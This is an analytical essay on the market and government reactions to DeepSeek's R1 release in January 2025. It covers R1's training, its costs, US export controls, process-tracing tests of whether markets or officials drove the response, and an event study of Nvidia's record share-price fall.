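# The response to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025: did markets or governments drive the AI race?

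## What DeepSeek released and why it mattered to companies and governments

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on published tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek sold access to R1 for less than 4 per cent of OpenAI's price and also let anyone download it for free. One week later, shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell by 17 per cent, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, Alan Turing Institute, 2025). US AI companies, Congress, the White House and the Chinese state all responded.

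People often describe such episodes as moves in an "AI race", which could mean a race between firms afraid of losing customers and investors or between governments afraid of falling behind a rival state. The DeepSeek release is useful for distinguishing the two because it happened on a known date and both companies and officials reacted to it in public.

### The company and its models

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) traced the company's history in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. By January 2025, DeepSeek had about 150 employees. Outside investors saw no business model and mostly stayed away, so High-Flyer paid for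 everything. DeepSeek could therefore set its prices without outside shareholders pressing its founder, Liang Wenfeng, for a profit.

In late December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model of the kind used in chatbots. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numerical values set during training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a great deal of computation.

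DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further into a reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the company's own paper, describes the method. For each problem in mathematics or programming, the model generated 16 answers, and a program checked whether each was correct. The training algorithm then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. R1-Zero, a trial version trained only in this way, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and its answers grew longer during training. Its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added further rounds of training to produce R1.

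R1 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. DeepSeek published them under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, but did not release its training data, so R1 is not fully open source. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, argued in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that any firm with suitable chips could sell access to R1, so the cost of renting those chips put a ceiling on the price. No government could recall the copies that users had downloaded. By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

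### How R1 compared with o1

OpenAI announced o1, the best-known reasoning model of the time, in September 2024. The company first sold a weaker version, o1-preview, and began offering developers the full model in December. The scores below are percentages, taken from Guo and colleagues for R1 and from OpenAI (2024) for both versions of o1. Prices are in US dollars per million tokens.

| | R1 | o1 | o1-preview |
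|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 | 42.0 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 97.3 | 96.4 | 85.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 | 41.3 |
| MMLU (general academic knowledge) | 90.8 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| Price of input | $0.55 | $15 | $15 |
| Price of output | $2.19 | $60 | $60 |

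In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, the research group Epoch AI counted 11 benchmark results that DeepSeek reported for both R1 and o1, with o1 ahead on six. Two of those six score the same programming contests in different ways, so the models are closer to even than the count suggests. Patel and colleagues complained that DeepSeek had left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead. That goes too far, since DeepSeek did publish six results on which o1 was ahead. But developers do tend to publish the tests that suit them, and for that reason Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better overall. OpenAI had also already shared much higher scores for o1's successor, o3.

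For most customers, the OpenAI model to compare with R1 was o1-preview, because in December OpenAI had opened the full o1 only to developers who spent at least $1,000 a month (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI makes the full version of its o1 reasoning model available*, 2024). A smaller developer in January could therefore choose between o1-preview and R1, which was much better at mathematics and cost about one twenty-seventh as much.

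R1's low price is weak evidence of how efficient the model was, though it still put pressure on OpenAI's margins. Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap to OpenAI's large profit margins and DeepSeek's willingness to sell near cost. Patel and colleagues also thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win market share, and pointed out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month earlier to little notice. A later SemiAnalysis study, *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), found that DeepSeek also kept its price down by offering slower service. It processed many users' requests together on each chip, which lowered the cost per token but left users waiting many seconds for a reply.

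### What the "$6 million" paid for

The figure of about $6 million that press coverage gave in January 2025 as the cost of DeepSeek's breakthrough was for V3 rather than R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates a cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours of computation on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Almost all of those hours went on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the figure is an estimate of what the hours would have cost to rent, not a record of what the company spent. The report states that the estimate excludes earlier research and test runs.

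DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 itself until September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. Using the same rate of $2 per chip-hour, Guo and colleagues reported 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for preparing training data and 41,000 for R1, or $294,000 in all. Adding the cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, which excludes salaries, abandoned experiments and the purchase of the chips.

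Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis criticized the headline figure for this reason, comparing it to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, and that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and another $944 million on running them. DeepSeek has not published accounts that would confirm or refute these outside estimates.

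Other critics suspected that DeepSeek had understated the training run itself, and here the evidence favours the company. Epoch AI checked the V3 figure with a standard rule, under which training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's cluster could do that much work in the reported 55 days at 23 per cent of its theoretical speed, a modest rate. Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. Another calculation, in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

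SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI were thus mostly answering different questions. DeepSeek could have spent about $6 million on the final training run and hundreds of millions to reach that point. The mistake was comparing the cost of one run with the entire budgets of American companies.

When single training runs are compared, DeepSeek is still well ahead of Meta, but by a smaller margin in chip-hours than in dollars. Taboga cited a Stanford AI Index estimate of $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, about 30 times the figure for V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour, the Llama run would have cost about $62 million, so much of the apparent thirtyfold advantage comes from the price assumed for an hour of computing. The elevenfold saving in chip-hours is still large,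 and DeepSeek achieved it on inferior chips.

### The chips and the export controls

Those chips were inferior because of US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) summarises the controls' stated purpose as limiting China's access to advanced chips and the AI applications that depend on them, including military ones, while keeping the United States in the lead.

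In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing the H800 for Chinese customers. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly, which is a handicap when thousands of chips must work on one model. The Commerce Department later conceded that its rules had let China buy chips good enough for training close to the cutting edge, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The department tightened the rules in October 2023, and Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) concluded that the new limits appeared to rule out the H800 as well. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully buy H800s for several months in 2023.

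By January 2025 Nvidia's main legal product for Chinese AI developers was the H20, a further modified chip with less computing power but plenty of memory. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and put 140 more Chinese organisations on its restricted list. On 15 January 2025, five days before DeepSeek released R1, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system to stop China from obtaining chips or computing power through third countries.

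DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and R1 on 512. It later added that it had used A100s for preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Nvidia confirmed that the H800s had reached DeepSeek before the restrictions on them took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Patel and colleagues, however, believed that DeepSeek also had access to about 10,000 H100s. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the ban, and that Nvidia denied it.

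### Two assumptions and two channels

American businesses and policymakers commonly believed that whoever had the most and the best chips would build the best AI. Companies that planned to spend heavily on data centres, and investors who valued Nvidia on the strength of those plans, assumed that better AI would need ever more chips. Taboga explained that if a company could train and run a model near the frontier for a fraction of the expected outlay, then forecasts of chip demand were too high. Patel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion because they expected AI laboratories to put the savings into still larger models and cheaper AI to attract more use.

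Officials assumed that China would stay behind if it could not get the chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* treats V3 as proof that export controls cannot entirely prevent a country from building models close to the frontier. That seems right, but it does not show that the controls had failed. DeepSeek trained on chips it bought through a gap in the 2022 rules that Washington had since closed, so R1 was a poor test of the rules in force when it came out. DeepSeek's own chief executive had said in 2024 that money was no obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Supporters of tighter controls and opponents of any controls could both cite R1.

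News of a rival's advance can change what companies and governments do through two channels. The *commercial channel* works through share prices, investors, customers, product prices and competition between firms. For example, Mercer and colleagues noted that some developers were writing add-ons for a popular code editor that used DeepSeek's model in place of GitHub's Copilot, a paid coding assistant. If GitHub cut its price to keep such customers, that would be an effect of the commercial channel. The *state channel* works through officials, legislators and state bodies acting on national security or national standing. For example, the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's app, citing security and ethical concerns that did not depend on any company losing customers or share value.

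The dates help distinguish the channels. For example, DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure had been public for about a month when Nvidia's shares fell.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and reports its training cost | Mercer and colleagues |
| 15 January 2025 | US Commerce Department issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration; Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, releases the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 | Mercer and colleagues |
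| 22 January | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, releases its low-priced model Doubao-1.5-pro | Mercer and colleagues |
| 24 January | R1 ties for first place with o1 and a Google model in a public ranking based on users' blind votes | Guo and colleagues |
| 25 January | Researchers in Hong Kong reproduce part of the R1 method on a much smaller model | Mercer and colleagues |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall by 17 per cent | Taboga |
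| 29 January | OpenAI suggests that DeepSeek may have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models | Mercer and colleagues |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model | Mercer and colleagues |

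## How to tell whether markets or officials carried the shock

Investors, technology companies and officials reacted to DeepSeek within a few days of one another. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, described Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington as fixated on the same thing that week. This timing is consistent with at least four accounts of who influenced whom.

### Four accounts

| Account | What led to the decision | What to expect if the account is right |
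|---|---|---|
| Commercial channel led | Competition, customers or investors | Companies change prices, products or spending even where officials do nothing |
| State channel led | Officials' own concern about the model | Officials act once they learn what the model can do, whether or not share prices fall |
| Relay | Officials' alarm at the market fall | Officials act only after 27 January, and would have done little without the fall |
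| Common cause | Press attention and app-store rankings, which moved investors and officials separately | Both groups react as attention rises, and officials would have acted even if share prices had held |

Each account applies to a single decision, because different accounts may be right for different decisions. For example, OpenAI could have changed a product to keep its customers in the same week that a senator, alarmed by the stock market, called for new export controls. Officials can also relay a shock to markets, but here the market fell before most of the prominent official statements, so this section checks whether the market relayed the shock to officials.

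Two causes can also work together. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend treating each combination as a separate hypothesis, so that only one hypothesis on the list can be true. An investigator could add "mostly a relay, with some common cause" to the table above, but the four simple hypotheses are enough to show how the reasoning works.

### Evidence an account must pass and evidence that nearly proves it

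Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event. The investigator works out what each rival explanation predicts about the event's details, then checks those details. Political scientists who use it often classify evidence using Stephen Van Evera's terms.

A *hoop test* is a test that a correct explanation must pass. For example, if a company cut its prices because of R1, it must have decided to do so after hearing of R1. An earlier decision would rule out this explanation, but a later one would only weakly support it, because companies also cut prices for other reasons.

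*Smoking-gun* evidence is evidence that rarely turns up unless the explanation is true. An internal email in which an executive orders a price cut because customers are leaving for DeepSeek would nearly prove that the commercial channel led. Not finding one would mean little, since companies seldom publish such emails.

Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, illustrates the difference with numbers. Take an explanation that is 40 per cent likely to be true. Suppose that a certain piece of evidence would turn up 20 per cent of the time if the explanation were true and 5 per cent of the time if it were false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability once someone finds it:

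(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 0.73

Finding the evidence therefore raises the probability from 40 to 73 per cent, while failing to find it lowers the probability only to 36 per cent. Passing a hoop test, by contrast, raises the probability only slightly, and failing one lowers it a lot. Bennett had earlier called hoop tests necessary and smoking guns sufficient, but withdrew those terms because no evidence makes an explanation completely certain or impossible.

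Fairfield and Charman would drop the named tests. They argue that evidence differs in degree and that its strength depends on the rival explanation being considered. For example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only alternative culprit is a stranger, but much weaker if the alternative is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. They use the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under a named rival. Bennett's example has a ratio of 4, which they consider too low for a smoking gun. They suggest treating evidence as decisive at about 30 decibels on their logarithmic scale, or a ratio of 1,000.

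Their objection matters for DeepSeek. A burst of official statements after 27 January is good evidence against the idea that only companies cared about R1, but it may be useless for deciding between a relay and a common cause. "Hoop test" and "smoking gun" are still convenient labels, as long as the analyst always names the rival explanation.

### Five tests, in order

The first test is whether the company or agency made its decision before the shock. This hoop test is easy to apply, but it must use the date of the decision, which may be much earlier than the announcement. The date of the shock also depends on the account, since R1 came out on 20 January but a relay through markets could begin only when they fell a week later. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that the administration was drawing up an AI action plan under an executive order from the week before the fall. The fall cannot have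 prompted that order, though it may have influenced the plan. People who skip this test tend to assume that whatever followed R1 was a response to it.

**Authority.** The next question is who had the power to decide. A company sets its own capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres), the Commerce Department writes export rules, and neither can make the other's decision. If only officials could take a decision, the commercial channel could have produced it only through them, and there should be some trace of the contact.

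This test also guards against counting announcements as policy. For example, a Navy spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the Navy's 24 January email warning about DeepSeek's app was a reminder of guidance from September 2023, with DeepSeek as the latest example. The email first went to fewer than 40 people, according to TechSpot. Although it looked like a new ban and shows that someone in the Navy had noticed DeepSeek before the market fell, the Navy had not adopted a new policy.

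People give different reasons to different audiences, so the most useful explanations are often in documents written for some other purpose. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* reports that American AI companies had called for federal support to build data infrastructure. Those companies had a reason to tell officials that DeepSeek threatened the country, whether or not DeepSeek had changed their own plans.

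Fairfield and Charman deal with this problem by treating testimony as evidence that a person made a statement, and leaving open whether it is true. They imagine a presidential adviser who says that the president's public appeals persuaded a congress to pass a pension reform. The adviser would probably say so if it were true, but might well say the same if the president's staff had bribed the legislators. A reader who takes stated motives at face value overlooks the second possibility.

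Earnings calls, where executives explain results to investors, are useful evidence because companies gain little there from talking about national security and face legal risk if they mislead shareholders. But executives on these calls give commercial reasons for almost anything, so a commercial reason is weak evidence that markets, rather than officials, carried the shock. Stronger evidence would be an executive telling investors that a government request had changed a spending plan, or a security official citing Nvidia's share price in a memo as a reason to act.

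**Exposure.** If competition drove the response, the companies whose products R1 could most easily replace should have reacted most. If security concerns drove it, the strongest reactions should have come from the agencies that handle secrets and the legislators who oversee them. If the shock passed from markets to officials, it should be clearest among officials responsible for the economy. If news about DeepSeek moved markets and officials separately, the size of each group's reaction should depend on how much of that news reached it. These predictions are loose because large companies and prominent legislators react visibly to most things.

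The final test is to compare R1 with a similar case in which markets did not fall. If officials reacted just as strongly in that case, markets are unlikely to have relayed the R1 shock to officials. DeepSeek's V3 is the obvious candidate. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is less suitable because the main US share indices fell about as much then as in January 2025, as Taboga found.

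Most of the evidence from these tests will be weak on its own. Bennett points out that several weak pieces can add up to a strong case if they are independent. That condition is hard to meet here, because comments from fifty legislators on the same morning's headlines are closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty.

### Stargate and the timing test

At the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, President Trump announced Stargate, a very large data-centre project by OpenAI and its partners. Judging by the dates alone, a reader could take it for the American reply to R1.

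The timing test all but rules that out. Companies cannot choose sites, raise money and agree terms for a project of that size in a day, so they must have decided on it before R1 appeared. Even if the shock began with V3 in late December, the partners would have had less than four weeks, which is still implausibly short.

The decision to build Stargate therefore falls outside this inquiry, because all four accounts describe how DeepSeek's advance changed what people did. Later changes to the project would need a separate test, since DeepSeek may have contributed if the partners enlarged Stargate after January. Fortune (2025) quoted one observer who thought that technology billionaires, if they were as influential as they believed, would convince Trump that the contest was existential and that investment would keep growing.

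### When the public noticed DeepSeek

If public attention drove both markets and officials, it must have risen before they reacted, or at least at the same time. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) provides some evidence on this, based on counts of DeepSeek mentions in 17 communities on the social network Bluesky between 1 January and 1 March 2025. Soon after R1's release, mentions rose slightly in the four groups closest to the technology: AI researchers, people with a general interest in AI, computer scientists and engineers. Groups further from the subject stayed largely quiet until 27 January, and activity in nearly all the groups with enough data peaked about a day and a half later.

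Huynh and colleagues also estimated how often people started posting about DeepSeek when nobody they followed in their community was doing so. Such posts suggest that people had heard the news elsewhere. On 27 January, the rate was 342 times its quiet-period level among economists and 19 times among AI researchers.

So specialists noticed the model a week before most other people noticed the news about it. Investors may have followed a similar pattern, since Taboga dates the main price movements to 24–27 January, after adoption figures and outside analyses of the model had begun to circulate. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an ally of Trump, was already publicly praising R1 on 24 January, according to TechSpot.

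The common-cause account narrowly passes this hoop test. Huynh and colleagues chose 27 January as the date of peak public attention because the app-store ranking, the press coverage and the sell-off had converged by then, so their data cannot show how much of the attention came from the sell-off. Bluesky users also do not represent fund managers or White House staff well.

### What officials said before 27 January

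Senior officials were worried about Chinese AI well before R1. On 13 January the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which the think tank FDD (2025) describes as the culmination of a series of increasingly strict controls. The same day, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, the outgoing national security adviser, to name the greatest threat to the country. Sullivan named the speed at which AI would transform the world, rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

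Five days later, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Sullivan warned that the next few years would determine whether China or America prevailed in AI. *Behind the Curtain* also reported that Biden's senior officials had said privately that they calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting ahead. It does not mention DeepSeek, although V3 had been out for three weeks. An Atlantic Council article published after the market fell said the interview had deserved more attention than it got.

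Officials therefore had a motive and their main policy instrument in place before R1. Official reactions to DeepSeek in particular are harder to find. The Navy's email of 24 January was a minor one. Prominent comment began on 27 January, when Trump spoke about DeepSeek. The next day the White House press secretary said that the National Security Council was "looking into" it, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). On 29 January the House Select Committee on the CCP, which deals with competition with China, sent a letter about export controls.

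These examples do not rule out that an official commented on V3 between 26 December and 26 January. Tim Fist testified to the House science committee that DeepSeek's impact "caught Washington off guard" even though its research was public, which is consistent with a month of near silence from officials. But Fist was asking Congress for a dedicated team to analyse foreign AI, so he was likely to stress how unprepared the government had been.

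### What the comparison with V3 can settle

DeepSeek published its cost estimate with V3 in late December, but the market did not fall then as it did in January after R1's release. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributes the January plunge in technology shares to the cost claim together with R1's low price.

V3's cost claim was evidently not enough by itself to alarm investors on the scale of 27 January. That counts against the simplest commercial account, in which investors reprice shares as soon as such a claim is public. If officials were also silent, their silence counts against the simplest state account, in which they react to a Chinese advance as soon as someone reports it. V3 is an imperfect comparison, though, because it was not a reasoning model, DeepSeek did not launch its app until 10 January, and V3 came out during the Christmas holidays in the last weeks of an outgoing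 administration.

A calculation shows how far official silence could take the argument. Suppose that officials said nothing of importance about DeepSeek before 27 January and a good deal in the days after. Give each account an equal starting probability of 25 per cent, which is one of the options that Fairfield and Charman suggest for avoiding bias at the outset. *The other probabilities below are invented for illustration.*

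| Account | Chance of silence before 27 January | Chance of statements afterwards, given the silence | Chance of both | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial channel led | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 11% |
| State channel led | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Relay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 42% |
| Common cause | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 42% |

The fourth column is the product of the two before it. Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 1.93, gives the updated probability. Silence is unlikely if the state channel led, because officials who track Chinese AI should have reacted to V3, or at least to R1. If the commercial channel led, officials had little reason to speak early and only some reason to speak later. A relay and a common cause both make early silence and later comment very likely.

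On these numbers, the combined probability of a relay or a common cause rises from 50 to 84 per cent. The likelihood ratio between a relay and a state-led response is 0.81 ÷ 0.10, or about 8, which is useful but far below 1,000. The ratio is also sensitive to the assumptions. Many officials were on holiday, leaving office or not yet in post, so silence might have been quite likely even if the state channel led. Raising the probability of silence in that case from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the ratio to 2.7 and leaves the state-led account with a probability of 14 per cent.

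The relay and the common cause remain equally likely in both versions. Officials would begin to speak at the same time under either account, because the press coverage, the app's rise to the top of the charts and the market fall all came together. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and adding more statements from the days after 27 January cannot help distinguish the two.

The best place to look for evidence is the weekend of 25–26 January, when the US stock market was closed and DeepSeek was already attracting attention. If messages showed that an official decided to act that weekend, before share prices fell, that would suggest that officials and investors reacted to DeepSeek separately. If officials lost interest once prices recovered, that would suggest that they had been reacting to the market. The House committee's letter hints at what such evidence might look like, since one footnote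 cites an article of 26 January on DeepSeek and the limits of US sanctions. Policy specialists were evidently discussing the subject before the market fell, but the committee's staff may not have read the article until afterwards.

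## The fall in share prices and its effect on AI spending

US stock exchanges were closed on Monday 20 January for a public holiday, so investors could first react to R1 the next day. They did little for most of that week, then sold technology shares heavily on Monday 27 January. It is harder to tell whether the fall changed what technology companies spent on AI. That question matters more here, because markets would not have done much to drive the AI race if only share prices had changed.

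### Why investors took a week

DeepSeek had disclosed its costs, prices and test scores by 20 January, but few people had read them. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a draft doctoral thesis in accounting, used Google searches to track American interest in DeepSeek. Searches jumped on the day of the release, climbed steadily and peaked on 28 January. On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

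In the first few days, investors also had only DeepSeek's word for most of its claims. By the weekend, users had ranked R1 level with o1 in blind votes, and researchers in Hong Kong had reproduced part of its training method. These results gave investors who had doubted the Chinese start-up more reason to believe its claims.

The app's popularity is a less obvious reason to sell chip shares, because it revealed nothing about the cost of training, and millions of new users would need more chips. But it showed investors that other investors were now paying attention to DeepSeek, which probably mattered to those who expected others to sell. The selling began in Asia on Monday and spread to Europe before Wall Street opened, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*.

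### What fell and what did not

Taboga measured price changes from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, a single trading day. In the table below, the figures for Marvell, Broadcom, SoftBank and ASML come from The Standard, and the figure for the equal-weighted index comes from *Stock Market Update*, by the financial news service Briefing.com. The rest are Taboga's.

| Share or index | Change | Connection to AI |
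|---|---|---|
| Marvell | −19.1% | Data-centre chips |
| Broadcom | −17.4% | Data-centre chips |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | Leading supplier of AI chips |
| SOX | −9.1% | Index of semiconductor companies |
| SoftBank (Japan) | −8.3% | Technology investor and Stargate partner |
| ASML (Netherlands) | −7% | Machines for making advanced chips |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | Develops AI models; buys and designs chips |
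| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | Index dominated by technology companies |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | OpenAI's main corporate backer; buys chips |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | Large US companies, weighted by market value |
| S&P 500, equal-weighted | +0.1% | The same companies, each counted equally |
| Amazon | +0.2% | Rents out computing power; buys chips |
| Meta | +1.9% | Gives its AI models away; buys chips |

Commentators that day gave two explanations for the fall in share prices. Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* mentions both: investors were hastily revising how much demand for chips they expected, and China was challenging American dominance. The two explanations differ on who should have lost most.

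The share price changes suggest that investors expected AI to need fewer chips, rather than that they thought China was beating the United States at AI. If they had feared a Chinese lead, the American companies that develop and sell AI models should have been among the biggest losers, but Meta and Amazon rose. The losses were closer to what lower demand for chips would cause, which is a fall in companies that sell chips, the machines that make them and the electricity that runs them, wherever those companies were based. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) reported that utilities fell alongside chipmakers. Competition from Chinese models wouldn't explain that fall, because American utilities don't compete with them. Chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI lost more than $1 trillion of market value in total, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside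 down* (2025).

The figures show that investors worried more about lower chip demand than about Chinese competition, but they do not rule out some worry about competition. Shares in Alphabet and Microsoft also fell, and both companies stood to lose if cheap open-weight models undercut the models they sold. Alphabet fell twice as far as Microsoft, although Microsoft depended more on OpenAI, the company R1 most directly challenged. Large buyers of chips also stood to save money if AI became cheaper to build, and that prospect may have offset some of the effect of fear of Chinese competition on their share prices.

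Share prices also reflect expected profits rather than national standing, so an official would have been wrong to read Monday's headlines as investors' judgment of American AI.

### Nvidia's abnormal return

An event study separates the effect of a piece of news from the general movement of the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return that the market's movement predicts:

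abnormal return = actual return − (sensitivity × market return)

A share's sensitivity to the market, usually called beta, is how much its price typically moves when the market moves by 1 per cent. Researchers estimate beta and a small constant from earlier trading, but the constant makes little difference over one day.

Nvidia closed at $142.62 on Friday and $118.58 on Monday, according to The American Bazaar, which is a return of −16.9 per cent. Suppose that Nvidia's beta was 2, *a round number assumed here for illustration*. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 per cent, so the market's movement predicts a fall of 3.0 per cent for Nvidia, and the abnormal return is:

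−16.9 − (2 × −1.5) = −13.9 per cent

But subtracting the market's return also removes part of the DeepSeek effect, because Nvidia was itself 6.8 per cent of the index on the Friday. Its fall took about 1.15 percentage points off the index (0.068 × 16.9). *Nvidia Almost Single-Handedly Takes Down the S&P 500* puts the effect at 1.2 points, or four-fifths of the whole decline. The rest of the index fell by only about 0.4 per cent.

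| Assumed beta | Abnormal return, using the full S&P 500 | Abnormal return, leaving Nvidia out of the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −14.6% | −16.3% |
| 2.0 | −13.9% | −16.1% |
| 2.5 | −13.1% | −15.9% |

With a beta of 2, the correction changes the result by 2.2 percentage points, or about $77 billion of Nvidia's market value. The choice of beta then hardly matters, because the corrected index barely moved. Even the corrected figure probably removes too much, since Broadcom, Marvell and Alphabet were still in the index and fell for the same reason as Nvidia. Studies of large technology companies generally face this problem because a few of these companies make up so much of the index. Cyprus Mail (2025) reports that the seven biggest made up a third of the S&P 500 and about 45 per cent of the Nasdaq 100.

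*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts Nvidia's loss of market value at $589 billion, while *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) puts it at $593 billion. The share price fell by $24.04, so the gap amounts to a small difference in the number of shares counted. On either figure, it was the largest one-day loss by any company on Wall Street until then, and more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set in September 2024.

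### How far Nvidia recovered

Some professionals immediately thought the market had overreacted. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, said in Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (2025) that he doubted Microsoft and others would abandon billions of dollars of planned chip purchases. Nvidia's shares rose about 9 per cent on Tuesday 28 January, recovering roughly two-fifths of the loss, but gave up most of that gain by the end of the week.

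By 25 February Nvidia was worth more than $3 trillion again and the S&P 500 had just set new records, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia had been worth about $3.5 trillion before the fall and $2.9 trillion after it, so it could pass $3 trillion by regaining only about a sixth of its loss. Its shares did not close above their 24 January price until June 2025, and in the meantime President Trump's tariffs had pulled down the whole market. Nvidia's slow recovery is therefore poor evidence either that investors kept worrying about DeepSeek or that they had been wrong to worry.

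### The companies that stood to gain

If R1 made AI cheaper, companies that use AI should have gained. Zhao (2026) tested this on US companies in the thesis *Open-source generative AI and firm value*. Zhao found that those more exposed to generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) earned an abnormal return 1.2 percentage points higher than those less exposed.

Zhao's draft covers 3,474 listed US firms, excluding AI developers and makers of computers and chips. Zhao searched the transcripts of their quarterly earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", and classed the 733 firms that had used such a term at least once as exposed. Zhao then added up each firm's abnormal returns over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January, using a model that adjusts for the market's movement, company size and the ratio of book value to market value, and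 compared exposed firms with others in the same industry.

The gain was larger among small and young firms and among those with high research spending. Zhao takes this to mean that investors valued R1's low price and a firm's ability to run it on its own computers without sending secrets to a supplier. AI developers and hardware makers, which Zhao analysed separately, had an average abnormal return of −4.6 per cent.

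Checks in the draft make the result more credible. Zhao found no similar gain in the six trading days before R1's release, or when sorting firms by how often they mentioned tariffs. The gain also appeared in a shorter window, 24 to 28 January, which excludes the announcement of Stargate on 21 January, an event that had its own effect on AI shares.

The result is still less certain than a sample of 3,474 suggests. All the returns come from the same few days, so anything that lifted software and service companies that week would have lifted many exposed firms. Comparing firms within industries only partly solves this. Zhao multiplies the 1.2 per cent by the exposed firms' total market value to estimate a gain of about $200 billion. That is probably too high, because the effect was stronger among smaller firms, while large firms make up most of the total value.

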